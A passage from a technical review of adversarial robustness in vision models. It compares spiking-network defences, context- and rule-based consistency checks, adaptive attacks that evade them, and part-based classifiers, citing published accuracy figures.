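If neurons near the threshold are the ones that flip, one defence is to move their potentials away from it. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises each neuron whose potential $V$ is within $\delta$ of the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, using the term $\max(0,\, \delta - |V - V_{\text{th}}|)$. It also adds random noise to the potentials, so that a small change alters a neuron's probability of spiking instead of switching the spike on or off. Combining this approach with SNN-RAT's training method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD at 8/255 from 14.18% to 33.13%.

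The penalty closely resembles the one that produced saturated neurons, and it could likewise shrink the gradient without stopping an attacker. An ablation on CIFAR-100 by Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggests that the penalty masks gradients, although they treat the sparser gradient as a benefit. Added to SNN-RAT's method, the penalty alone raised accuracy under one-step FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered it under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. The noise alone raised accuracy under PGD to 9.1%, and the two together raised it to 9.3%, so nearly all of the gain under this stronger attack came from the noise.

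The 33.13% is probably too high as well, because accuracy was still falling when the attack stopped, from 38.07% after 20 steps to 33.13% after 40. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with gradients averaged over three draws of the noise. Their method beat an older defence, the penalty for dense gradients, by about 3 points under plain PGD (12.91% against 9.78%) but by only 0.3 points under this attack (7.53% against 7.20%).

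Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, retested the method without adversarial training. They used several surrogates and a rate-based gradient, and reported the result of the strongest attack. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 0.18%, compared with 6.14% in the original paper, and after 50 steps it was zero. The retest ran the network for eight time steps instead of four, so it is not an exact repeat. It also did not cover the combination with adversarial training, so nobody has yet checked the 33.13% with better gradients.

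### Random inputs

Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a defence that adds randomness to the input. At each time step, it rounds each pixel at random to one of the two nearest levels on a coarse scale, with probabilities that preserve the pixel's average value. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 80% and 1 with a probability of 20%. A two-level scale gives Poisson encoding, and a very fine one gives direct encoding.

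Adding the three-level version to SNN-RAT's method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.12% to 26.63% under 50-step PGD and lowered clean accuracy from 92.14% to 88.91%. However, accuracy was 48.43% under 10-step Auto-PGD and only 33.71% under ordinary 10-step PGD, although the two attacks had been about equally strong without the random rounding. Noise evidently disrupts Auto-PGD's step-size rule, as it seems to have done with VOneNet, and the paper doesn't describe averaging gradients over several draws. An attack designed to handle the randomness would probably lower the 26.63% too.

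Wang, Zhao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with Poisson encoding, averaging over ten random draws of the encoding at each step. Their strongest attack left the network with at most 36.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest figure for any spiking network in their tests on that dataset. This figure is also one of the less reliable ones, because the attack ran for only 50 steps and ten draws may be too few. The network's accuracy on clean images was only 71.81%.

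### Comparison with ordinary networks

Özdenizci and Legenstein provide the closest comparison, because they built each spiking network from an ordinary one. They trained an ordinary network adversarially, copied its weights, replaced its ReLUs with spiking neurons and set each layer's thresholds based on its typical inputs. Then they fine-tuned the weights and thresholds on one-step adversarial examples. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG11, an 11-layer network, under 20-step PGD at 8/255. The attacks used all 19 gradient variants on the spiking networks but needed only one on the ordinary networks, because their gradients are exact.

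| Training of the original network | Ordinary | Spiking |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.09% | 0.74% |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 21.15% | 13.18% |
| TRADES at 2/255 | 32.94% | 19.65% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 53.38% | 26.90% |

A more robust original network gives a more robust spiking network, but conversion loses between 38% and 50% of the robust accuracy in the adversarially trained cases. Part of the loss may come from the fine-tuning, which used a perturbation budget of only 2/255, even for the last network, because larger perturbations made spiking training unstable. Conversion still gave higher robust accuracy than direct training with TRADES, which reached only 6.70%. The spiking networks' robust accuracy could be lower still under the adaptive surrogate, which did not exist at the time. The ordinary network in the last row has 85.07% clean accuracy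 and keeps 45.05% even under AutoAttack, so it beats the Poisson network on both clean and robust accuracy.

Spiking networks may be better suited to event cameras, which report changes in brightness at each pixel as separate events instead of taking whole pictures. On a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with such a camera, the adaptive surrogate and new optimiser lowered the upper bound on an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 63.9% to 50.9%. This is still far higher than the results on photographs, but the attack used the same budget of 8/255, which suits event data poorly because an event either happens or does not, and a small fraction of one has no physical meaning. Attacks that add, remove or shift whole events would be a fairer test. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) does this by changing the timing of the spikes.

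## Checking predictions against known relations between objects and labels

The defences described so far copy features of the brain. The other family checks a network's answers against facts about the world, for instance that stop signs stand at crossings, trains run on tracks and every cat is an animal. These checks catch most attacks that aren't designed to evade them. But in the most direct test of an attack designed to evade such a check, about 80% of attempts to make a network mislabel an object succeeded undetected.

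### Learning what belongs in a scene

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) added a context check to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. Their main example is a stop sign with stickers that make the detector label it as a speed limit sign. The picture still contains a zebra crossing, which rarely appears with a speed limit sign.

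Nobody writes these facts down. The system learns them from ordinary pictures:

1. It links each proposed region to all the others and to the scene as a whole, and updates the region's features with information from them. The result depends on which objects appear together, their relative sizes and their positions.
2. It records a "context profile" for each region, which consists of the region's own features and a set of numbers that describe how the surroundings changed them.
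3. For each category, it trains an autoencoder to reproduce the profiles of clean objects in that category.

If the detector labels a stop sign at a crossing "speed limit sign", the system passes the region's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs. That autoencoder was not trained on stop signs at crossings, so it reproduces the profile badly. The system flags any region whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

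Li and colleagues tested the check on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 kinds of object, and on COCO, which has 80 kinds and more objects per picture. The attacks made the detector mislabel an object, miss it, or report one that wasn't there. The AUC, which is the chance that a random attacked region has a larger error than a random clean one, was between 87% and 99%, depending on the attack and the dataset. Guessing would score 50%. They also collected 1,000 altered stop signs that the detector had mislabelled and counted how many the check caught at different false alarm rates.

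| False alarms on clean regions | Caught by the full check | Caught using the region's own features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% |
| 5% | 89% | 83% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% |

Explicit context helps most when false alarms must be rare. Otherwise, the region's own features account for much of the check's performance, though they also contain some context because the later layers of a network combine information from most of the image. A simpler check that only counted which objects appear together had an AUC of 60.5% for mislabelled objects on COCO, compared with 95.9% for the full check.

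The false-alarm rates are per region, and Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per picture. If each of 300 regions independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 26% of clean pictures would have at least one. False alarms in overlapping regions tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%.

All the attacks in these tests targeted only the detector. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about Faster R-CNN but does not try to evade the context check.

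### Rules from a scene graph

The context profiles are long lists of numbers, so a person cannot read off why the system flagged a region. Yang, Kerce and Fekri (2022), in *LOGICDEF*, used readable rules instead. Their system works on a scene graph, a list of the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as "has", "on" and "near". A typical rule is

$$\text{Train}(X) \leftarrow \text{Has}(X, Y) \wedge \text{Door}(Y) \wedge \text{On}(X, Z) \wedge \text{Tracks}(Z)$$

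which means that something with a door that stands on tracks is a train. If an attacker makes the classifier label the train as a cat, the door and the tracks still point to a train.

A learned search finds rules that predict an object's class from the scene graphs of about 56,000 training pictures in Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have annotated objects and relations. Each rule gets a confidence $\lambda$ equal to its precision, the share of cases in which it is right. For example, "has an engine" predicts an aeroplane with a confidence of 0.94. Another 297 rules come from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts. Yang and colleagues turn a fact such as "a cat has a tail" into the rule "something that has a tail is a cat". Dogs have tails too, so the rules are evidence for a label but don't prove it.

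To combine the rules with the classifier's probability $f_c(x)$ for each class $c$, the system computes

$$M_c(x) \propto f_c(x)\, \exp\Big(\pi \sum_{j} \lambda_j R_{j,c}(x)\Big)$$

where $R_{j,c}(x)$ is 1 if rule $j$ supports class $c$ for this object and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is a constant that Yang and colleagues set to 20. A single rule with a confidence of 0.9 therefore multiplies a class's probability by $e^{18}$, or about 66 million. Suppose an attacked classifier is almost certain of "cat" and gives "train" a probability of one in a million. If one such rule supports "train" and none supports "cat", "train" ends up 66 times as likely as "cat".

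The system gives the rules so much weight that it could easily mistake a bird for an aeroplane, since both have wings and a tail. It therefore considers only the 15 classes whose typical features are closest to the object's in the classifier's last convolutional layer.

The attacker pasted a patch with freely chosen pixels over up to a fifth of one object. The classifier had 150 possible classes and was right only 36.1% of the time on clean pictures.

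| Defence against the patch | Relations from a neural network | Relations from human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet rules | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Rules from training pictures | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Both | 31.6% | 34.9% |

Adversarial training kept 15.2% accuracy. Yang and colleagues emphasise that their best result, 34.9%, is 97% of the clean accuracy, but that clean accuracy is for the classifier without rules, so the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the benefit of extra information. For buildings, the defended system scored 80.4% under attack, while the classifier alone scored 63.9% on clean pictures. The defence evidently adds knowledge that the classifier lacked, which would probably also help without an attack.

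The best result also relies on relations that people annotated, which no patch can change. In all the tests, the system received the correct box around every object, and the attacker ignored both the rules and the scene graph. The labels of neighbouring objects, such as the tracks, come from the same classifier, so an adaptive attacker could remove the evidence for a train with a few more patches. The attacker could also change the object's features until the true class is no longer among the 15 candidates, after which no rule could restore it.

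### Changing the whole scene

An attacker can get past a context check by changing the context as well. Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, attacked a check that accepts a list of labels if every pair on it has appeared together in some training picture. Changing a crosswalk's label to "boat" fails this check if the list still includes a stop sign. Also changing the stop sign's label to "water" gives a plausible scene with a person, a boat and water.

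The attacker runs their own detector to list the objects in the picture and picks a wrong label for one of them. For every other object, the attacker chooses a label that occurs together with the first wrong label. If several labels qualify, the attacker picks the one that is easiest to achieve, based on success rates measured in advance on their own detector. Finally, the attacker uses PGD to perturb the whole picture to produce all the chosen labels at once. The attacker submits one picture and gets no feedback from the system under attack.

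Cai and colleagues tested this on 500 PASCAL VOC images with two to six objects each. An attack counted as successful only if the chosen object got the intended wrong label and the full list of labels passed the check. The attacker's own detector was Faster R-CNN. The last two columns give the range over three other detectors.

| Budget | Same detector, context ignored | Same detector, context kept plausible | Other detectors, context ignored | Other detectors, context kept plausible |
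|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 30.4% | 70.6% | 14–18% | 23–28% |
| 20/255 | 35.2% | 88.2% | 24–31% | 44–53% |
| 50/255 | 34.0% | 92.6% | 25–30% | 51–62% |

About a third of the attacks that ignored context succeeded on the attacker's own detector, because a random wrong label sometimes fits the scene. Planning the other labels more than doubled the success rate on that detector and raised it by at least half on the other detectors.

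Feedback from queries raises the attack's success rate further. *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that tries a series of plausible scenes, based on which objects appear together and on their positions and sizes. In the later work, a version that used only co-occurrence and up to five queries raised success against the other detectors at 10/255 to between 36% and 46%.

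A list of allowed pairs is a crude check, and the context profiles of Li and colleagues capture much more. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked the profile-based check in *ADC*. Shasha Li, who had led the design of that check, also co-led the attack.

The attack can't follow one gradient through the whole system, because the predicted label determines which autoencoder checks the prediction, and the autoencoders are separate from the detector. Yin and colleagues therefore attack in three steps. They first perturb the picture until the detector gives the wrong label. Then they keep the picture fixed and adjust the context profiles until the autoencoders reproduce them well. Finally, they perturb the picture again so that the detector produces both the wrong label and the adjusted profiles.

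They set the alarm threshold to flag 10% of clean pictures and used a budget of 10/255. The table gives the share of all attempts that both fooled the detector and escaped the check, calculated by multiplying the two rates they report.

| Attacker's goal | VOC, check ignored | VOC, check attacked | COCO, check ignored | COCO, check attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel an object | 19% | 80% | 11% | 73% |
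| Hide an object | 30% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Make an object appear | 39% | 66% | 15% | 57% |

The attack changed scenes in ways nobody had specified. When it turned a car into a television, the detector also labelled part of the car park as a table. When it turned a car into a bicycle, a person appeared on top of the "bicycle". Success rates fell as the number of objects in the picture grew, presumably because the attacker had to keep more objects consistent. The check is probably weaker than these figures indicate, because Yin and colleagues used only one iteration for each of the last two stages.

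### What the attacker has to know

A defender might reply that real attackers can seldom meet the conditions for such an attack. They need to know which objects the system expects to see together, have a good model of the detector, and alter several objects at once. Cai and colleagues concede that the attacker's data and context model will rarely match the victim's exactly.

The context is the easiest of these to learn. Anyone can count how often objects appear together in a public dataset, and street scenes in one dataset resemble those in another. Yin and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the design of the check but had neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker trained a copy of the whole system on different pictures of the same kind. The mislabelling attack succeeded in 81% of attempts, about as often as with full knowledge.

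Not knowing the detector is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. With an unfamiliar detector and a budget of 10/255, about three quarters of the zero-query attacks failed. But most of that protection doesn't come from the context check, since perturbations often fail to transfer between detectors even without one. The copy in the *ADC* test had the same architecture as the original, which may explain why the attack transferred much better there.

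The need to alter several objects might stop an attacker who works with stickers on a single road sign. All the context-consistent attacks in these studies were digital, and most changed the whole picture. When Yin and colleagues confined the perturbation to the target object, 59% of the mislabelling attacks still succeeded, so changing the surroundings helps but isn't essential. The evidence from digital attacks is therefore mostly against the objection, but none of these studies printed such a perturbation and photographed it, which would be a fairer test.

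### Turning a logical rule into a penalty

Relations between objects in a scene are mostly statistical, but relations between labels can be strict. A boat next to a stop sign is unusual but possible, whereas a picture of a cat is always a picture of an animal, so a classifier that assigns both "cat" and "not an animal" must be wrong about one of them. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) applied rules of this kind to classifiers that can give one image several labels, in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*.

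The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each label, so a rule that is simply true or false has to become a formula that works on intermediate values. The rule "every cat is an animal" fails when "cat" is true and "animal" is false. If $f_{\text{cat}}$ and $f_{\text{animal}}$ are the scores, then $1 - f_{\text{animal}}$ is the score for "not an animal", and multiplying stands in for "and":

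$$\hat\phi = f_{\text{cat}}\,(1 - f_{\text{animal}})$$

If the scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal", the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the score for "animal" rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. The penalty is a smooth function of the scores, so gradient descent can reduce it.

Other rules work the same way. "No vehicle is an animal" gives $f_{\text{vehicle}} f_{\text{animal}}$. A rule that every image has at least one label gives the product of all the terms $1 - f_i$, which is large only if every score is low. Without this rule, an attacker could satisfy "every cat is an animal" just by pushing both scores to zero.

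The total penalty $\varphi(x)$ is a weighted sum over all the rules. Melacci and colleagues add it to the training loss, including on images without labels, so that the network learns to give consistent answers on ordinary images. After training, the system rejects any image whose penalty exceeds a threshold $\tau$, set to reject about 10% of clean validation images. The researchers expected adversarial examples to have larger penalties, because training enforces the rules only on and near real images.

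The main test used photographs of seven animals, with 26 further labels such as "mammal" and "bird" and rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". Other tests used CIFAR-100, where each of 100 classes belongs to one of 20 broader groups, and a dataset that labels objects and their parts.

### An attack that includes the rules

Because the penalty is differentiable, an attacker can use it too. Melacci and colleagues built an attack that minimises

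$$\ell_{\text{true}}(x') - \ell_{\text{wrong}}(x') + \alpha\, \varphi(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell_{\text{true}}$ and $\ell_{\text{wrong}}$ are the network's raw scores for the true class and for the highest-scoring wrong one. The last term steers the search towards wrong answers that satisfy the rules.

Sotgiu (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, traces attacks on a photograph of an albatross step by step. An attack that doesn't use the rules changes the label to "ostrich", but the penalty stays above the threshold and the system rejects the image. An attack that uses the rules also changes the label to "ostrich" first, then lowers the penalty until the system accepts the image.

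The table shows the results for the animal photographs at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An attacked image counts as correct if the system labels it correctly or rejects it, while a rejected clean image counts as an error. In the two versions of Auto-PGD, the attacker knows the network but not the rules. In the last column, the attacker knows neither and transfers perturbations from another network.

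| Use of the rules | Clean | Attack with the rules | Auto-PGD, untargeted | Auto-PGD, targeted | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 25.6% | 21.9% | 12.9% | 51.2% |
| In training | 99.1% | 31.7% | 51.1% | 18.0% | 76.7% |
| To reject images | 92.7% | 39.3% | 36.8% | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| Both | 93.2% | 60.7% | 66.6% | 97.3% | 98.3% |

Targeted Auto-PGD is the strongest attack on the ordinary network, but the system with both uses of the rules resists it almost completely and would score 97.3% if this were the only attack tested. The attack that includes the rules lowers the score to 60.7%, which is still well above the ordinary network's 25.6%.

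The true figure is probably lower. Untargeted Auto-PGD had less information than the attack with the rules, but did slightly better against the network that only rejects images. The margin was wider (47.8% against 56.8%) in a version where only the network's last layer was retrained. The attack with the rules must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. Melacci and colleagues note that Auto-PGD has the better optimiser. Adding the penalty to Auto-PGD would be a simple way to combine both advantages, but they did not try it.

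The budget was also small. An $\ell_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by a third of a colour step. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that their attack always escapes detection once the budget is large enough.

They argue that in many practical settings the attacker won't know the rules. But facts such as "every cat is an animal" are hardly secret, and an attacker could guess most of a rule set from the list of labels. Their own experiments suggest that the protection depends heavily on the attacker's ignorance. When they deleted the rules about mammals and birds, the system caught fewer attacks by someone who didn't know the rules. Against an attacker who did, there was no clear relation between the number of rules and robustness. (Adding or altering four false rules did surprisingly little harm, because the correct ones partly made up for them.)

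### Errors that break no rule

A check catches only errors that break its rules, so its value depends on which wrong answers the rules exclude. The rules for CIFAR-100 don't exclude any wrong class. Only 100 of the 100 × 20 = 2,000 possible combinations of a class and a broader group are consistent, so a network that chose both at random would break the rules 95% of the time. But an attacker can reach any of the 99 wrong classes without breaking the rules by changing the group to match. For the four other classes in the true class's group, the attacker only has to change the class.

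Melacci and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100, where many of the attacked images had high scores for both a wrong class and the group that class belongs to. Training with the rules and rejecting inconsistent images raised accuracy under the attack that used the rules from 29.0% to only 37.6%. The $\ell_2$ budget was just 0.03, about a seventh of a colour step per value on a 32 × 32 image.

An attacker can easily change both answers because they come from one network and share nearly all its layers. A perturbation that makes the features look like a tulip's raises the scores for "tulip" and "flower" at once. Rules about parts and habits constrain the attacker more because an albatross and an ostrich differ in several labels, so the gains were larger on the animal photographs.

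Context checks have the same gap. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes each picture as a sentence in which every word is an object and its rough position in a 3 × 3 grid. A language model trained on such sentences predicts each word from the others, and the least probable word determines the picture's score. This check needs only the object detector's output, so it works with any object detector.

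The check detected mislabelled objects on COCO well, with an AUC of 84% to 86%, but its AUC for hidden objects was only 55%, barely above chance. COCO images contain almost eight objects on average, and a street scene with one car missing still looks ordinary. Yin and colleagues also found that the check could not detect a bus mislabelled as a car, because cars appear in the same places as buses.

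One argument is that errors which fit the context tend to be less dangerous, because a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it. This is reasonable for mislabelling, but it doesn't cover hidden objects. A street scene is just as plausible without a particular pedestrian, and missing that person could be fatal.

The context profiles of Li and colleagues did much better on hidden objects, with an AUC of 98% on COCO, because they use the visual features of each region as well as the final labels. However, those features come from the network under attack, and the adaptive attack on that system hid objects without being detected in 69% of attempts. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) extends attacks of this kind to classifiers that assign several labels to each image.

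### Vision-language models as checkers

Handwritten rules and counts of objects cover only a small part of what people know. A vision-language model, trained on pictures together with text, contains much more of this knowledge and could compare a picture with many descriptions at once. Recent work uses these models mainly to detect attacks on the models themselves.

*VALD* (2026) presents a defence that needs no extra training. A quick two-stage test lets most clean pictures through. For the others, the system makes several slightly altered copies, collects the model's response to each, and keeps what the responses have in common. The assumption is that a real object will still be recognisable after small alterations, while the effect of a perturbation will disappear.

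The altered copies can still agree on a wrong answer. In one example, heavy noise covered a picture of two motorcycles. The model reported a third motorcycle in most of the copies, so the final description had three. That noise was not designed to survive the alterations, but an attacker could optimise a perturbation over many altered copies, as in the attacks on randomised defences, to look for this kind of consistent error.

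Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, instead check consistency across descriptions. They measure how strongly a picture matches a wide range of general prompts, then build a profile from the average match for each category of prompt, the relations between prompts, the distance from the patterns of clean pictures, and the stability under weak alterations. A small classifier uses this profile to decide whether the picture is adversarial. It separated clean and attacked pictures well when trained on the same kind of attack, and less well but still usefully on new kinds of attack.

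Unlike most designers of consistency checks, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested adaptive attacks aimed at their detector. They describe the response profile as a complementary signal. This modest claim is appropriate because an attacker may be able to change all the responses together. A model such as CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, and every response depends on the same numerical encoding of the picture, so controlling that encoding is enough. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks four open models this way, using a multi-step version of FGSM that works only through each model's image encoder.

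## Recognising an object by its parts

Unlike the checks on relations, which use an object's surroundings or which labels go together, a part-based classifier uses the parts of the object itself. It first detects a head, a torso and two legs, for example, then uses them to classify the picture as a bird. These classifiers are somewhat harder to attack than ordinary networks of the same size, but at the usual perturbation budgets nearly all of their robustness comes from adversarial training. The ablations also provide little evidence that the advantage comes from information about how the parts fit together.

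The idea comes from recognition-by-components, a theory that the psychologist Irving Biederman published in 1987. It holds that people divide an object into its main parts and recognise it from those parts and their arrangement. If a network worked this way, an attacker who wanted it to classify a bird as a cat would have to change several parts at once. Suppose an attack can change any one part 60% of the time. If the parts fail independently, an assumption on which the argument depends heavily, the attack will change all four parts of a bird in only 13% of attempts.

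### ROCK

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier called ROCK that follows the theory closely:

1. A segmentation network divides the picture into a 28 × 28 grid and gives each cell a probability for every part of every category ("bird head", "cat leg") and for the background.
2. For each category in turn, the system labels each cell with that category's most probable part, unless the background is at least as probable as all of the category's parts together.
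3. It keeps the largest connected patch of each part and discards the rest as probable mistakes.
4. A judgement block checks the patches against a list of links that people wrote down, such as "a bird's head joins its torso". Two parts are linked if their patches touch.

The score for category $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the picture contains link $r$ and 0 if it does not, $P_r$ adds up the part probabilities over the two linked patches, and $N_r$ is the number of times the link occurs in the training pictures. The highest score wins.

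Suppose the head–torso link has $N = 800$ and $P = 60$, and the torso–leg link has $N = 200$ and $P = 50$. The bird's score is then 58. If an attacker turns a thin strip of cells at the neck into background, the first link disappears and the score drops to 10. Nearly every cell still has the right label, so the rules can help an attacker as well as a defender.

Because $m_r$ is either 0 or 1, it has no useful gradient, so Li, Wang and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around this. Four attack the segmentation by pushing the cells towards any wrong label, the parts of another picture, background, or random labels that break up the patches. The fifth follows the score but ignores $m_r$. The researchers then ran AutoAttack with the gradient from the most effective of the five.

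The tests used three datasets with part labels: a simple one of faces and bodies, Pascal-Part-C (8,609 pictures in 10 categories) and PartImageNet-C (20,509 pictures in 125 categories). The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack without adversarial training. The ordinary networks are three classifiers whose clean accuracy is about the same as ROCK's or slightly lower.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary networks | ROCK |
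|---|---|---|
| Faces and bodies, 2/255 | 12.0–18.7% | 43.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | 2.7–3.9% | 23.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C, 2/255 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 | 19.3–22.2% | 28.7% |
| PartImageNet-C, 1/255 | 2.7–4.8% | 9.2% |

ROCK is clearly ahead, but at two colour steps it loses most of its accuracy on Pascal-Part-C. Attacks that only query the model did worse than the gradient attacks; the reverse would have been a symptom of gradient masking. But none of the five attacks was designed to cut particular links, and none replaced $m_r$ with a smooth function, which is the standard way to attack a step that has no gradient. Xiao Li, who co-led the work, also led a later paper that says this step may have made ROCK look more robust than it is.

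With adversarial training, the networks can be compared at the normal budget of 8/255. Under standard PGD training, ROCK beat the best ordinary network by only about one point on each of the two harder datasets (26.8% against 25.5%, and 11.8% against 10.5%). Under the strongest training recipe, which adds two refinements to TRADES, ROCK beat ordinary networks of similar size by four to six points. The best version of ROCK, which contains a larger network, reached 33.1% on Pascal-Part-C and 20.4% on PartImageNet-C.

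### Parts, rules and outlines

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of ROCK. These figures are for PGD attacks on networks without adversarial training.

| Version | Pascal-Part-C, 1/255 | PartImageNet-C, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with the same backbone | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Segments whole objects | 14.4% | 24.9% |
| Segments parts, no rules | 19.4% | 27.9% |
| Parts and rules, all links equal | 27.5% | 30.9% |
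| Complete ROCK | 28.2% | 31.3% |

On Pascal-Part-C, learning to outline whole objects accounts for about nine points of the gain, learning to outline parts for five, and the rules for eight. The contribution from the rules is the least certain because they also remove the gradient, so some of it may well be gradient masking.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much of the rules' benefit comes from human knowledge. The researchers had an algorithm divide objects into parts without any labels, and counted which of these nameless parts usually touch. They used the counts in place of written rules. On 45 categories at 1/255, this version kept 19.6% accuracy, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with real part labels and at most 8.0% for ordinary networks. Most of the gain therefore survives without anyone saying what a head is or where it belongs. (The 45 categories were those where the automatic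 parts looked reasonable, and clean accuracy fell by eight points.)

### A part-based model without written rules

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, left out the written rules and made every step differentiable. A segmentation network outlines the parts, and a tiny classifier chooses the category from these outlines without seeing the picture. In one version, the classifier receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of its centre, and its height and width. Both networks train together on adversarial examples, with the loss

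$$L = (1 - c)\,L_{\text{class}} + c\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

where $c$ sets how much the outlines matter. The complete model has 26.7 million parameters, against 25.6 million for the ResNet50 it was compared with, so size does not explain the results.

Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The TRADES rows use a setting that favours clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | ResNet50 | Part-based model |
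|---|---|---|---|
| PartImageNet, 11 broad classes | PGD | 74.7% / 37.7% | 86.5% / 39.2% |
| People and vehicles in street scenes | PGD | 79.5% / 68.4% | 94.2% / 69.9% |
| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | PGD | 47.1% / 37.8% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| PartImageNet, 11 broad classes | TRADES | 90.6% / 7.7% | 90.8% / 24.1% |
| People and vehicles in street scenes | TRADES | 96.7% / 52.5% | 97.1% / 63.0% |
| PASCAL-Part, 5 classes | TRADES | 80.2% / 12.6% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

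The part-based model offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than the ResNet50. The increases of 10 to 17 points in robust accuracy all come from settings where the ResNet50 had lost much of its robustness in exchange for clean accuracy. When training aimed for robustness, the part-based model gained less than two points in robust accuracy, and its main benefit was higher accuracy on clean images.

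These figures are more reliable than ROCK's because nothing in the model blocks the gradient, accuracy fell below 2% at a budget of 32/255, and a query-only attack was much weaker than PGD. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks that first fooled the segmentation network. A few did slightly better than plain PGD, but none beat AutoAttack.

### The part detector as the weak point

Without adversarial training, the part-based models classified 95% of clean PartImageNet images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones, the same robust accuracy as an ordinary ResNet50. The classifier's reliability is limited by the accuracy of the outlines it receives from the segmentation network. An attack aimed at that network cut its accuracy to below 10%, but after adversarial training its accuracy stayed above 60%.

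The successful attacks on the adversarially trained models also reveal a flaw in the argument from independence. They usually left the outlines of the parts and the border between object and background in the right place, but changed the labels of most parts to those of another class. Because one network labels all the parts, the attacker did not have to fool it about each part separately.

The arrangement of the parts also seems to matter little to the model, although people use it, according to the theory. In another version of the model, the tiny classifier receives each outline as a coarse 4 × 4 grid. Shrinking the grid to a single cell removes all information about where a part is and leaves only how much of it there is. With the same training settings, both grid sizes gave 39.9% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy.

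### What part labels buy

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the same models without part labels, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the design. On PartImageNet, the two versions had robust accuracies of 39.6% and 39.9%, slightly higher than with the labels (39.4% and 39.2%), but clean accuracy fell from about 86% to between 77% and 78%. In this comparison, the labels improved only clean accuracy, and the small gain in robustness came from the design. Labels that take less work to produce gave nearly the same clean accuracy: up to 83.5% with outlines of whole objects, 84.1% with boxes around the parts, and 82.6% with a single point per part.

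The researchers also drew outlines for only a tenth of the pictures and used a segmentation model to label the rest. This lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and did not reduce robustness. Doubling the number of training pictures, without adding hand-drawn outlines, raised the robust accuracy of the plain ResNet50 from 37.7% to 41.9%, a larger increase than adding parts had produced.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) reports theory and experiments in which finer labels do improve robustness. The largest practical test is in Xiao Li's later paper, *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 91,000 ImageNet pictures, more than five minutes each. Adding 9,000 pictures from an older dataset gave 100 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A segmentation model trained on these pictures then labelled the rest of ImageNet.

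Their new classifier is an ordinary ResNet50 that no longer classifies objects from their parts. During adversarial training, small extra branches predict part outlines at three resolutions. The designers remove these branches afterwards, so the parts serve only as an additional training signal. The table gives results on the full ImageNet, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
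|---|---|---|
| No part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Part labels, final design | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| Final design, whole-object outlines | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| Part labels at one resolution | 67.3% | 36.9% |
| Part labels at two resolutions | 67.6% | 37.1% |
| Three resolutions, no links from later to earlier layers | 67.4% | 36.9% |
| Final design, hand-made labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% |
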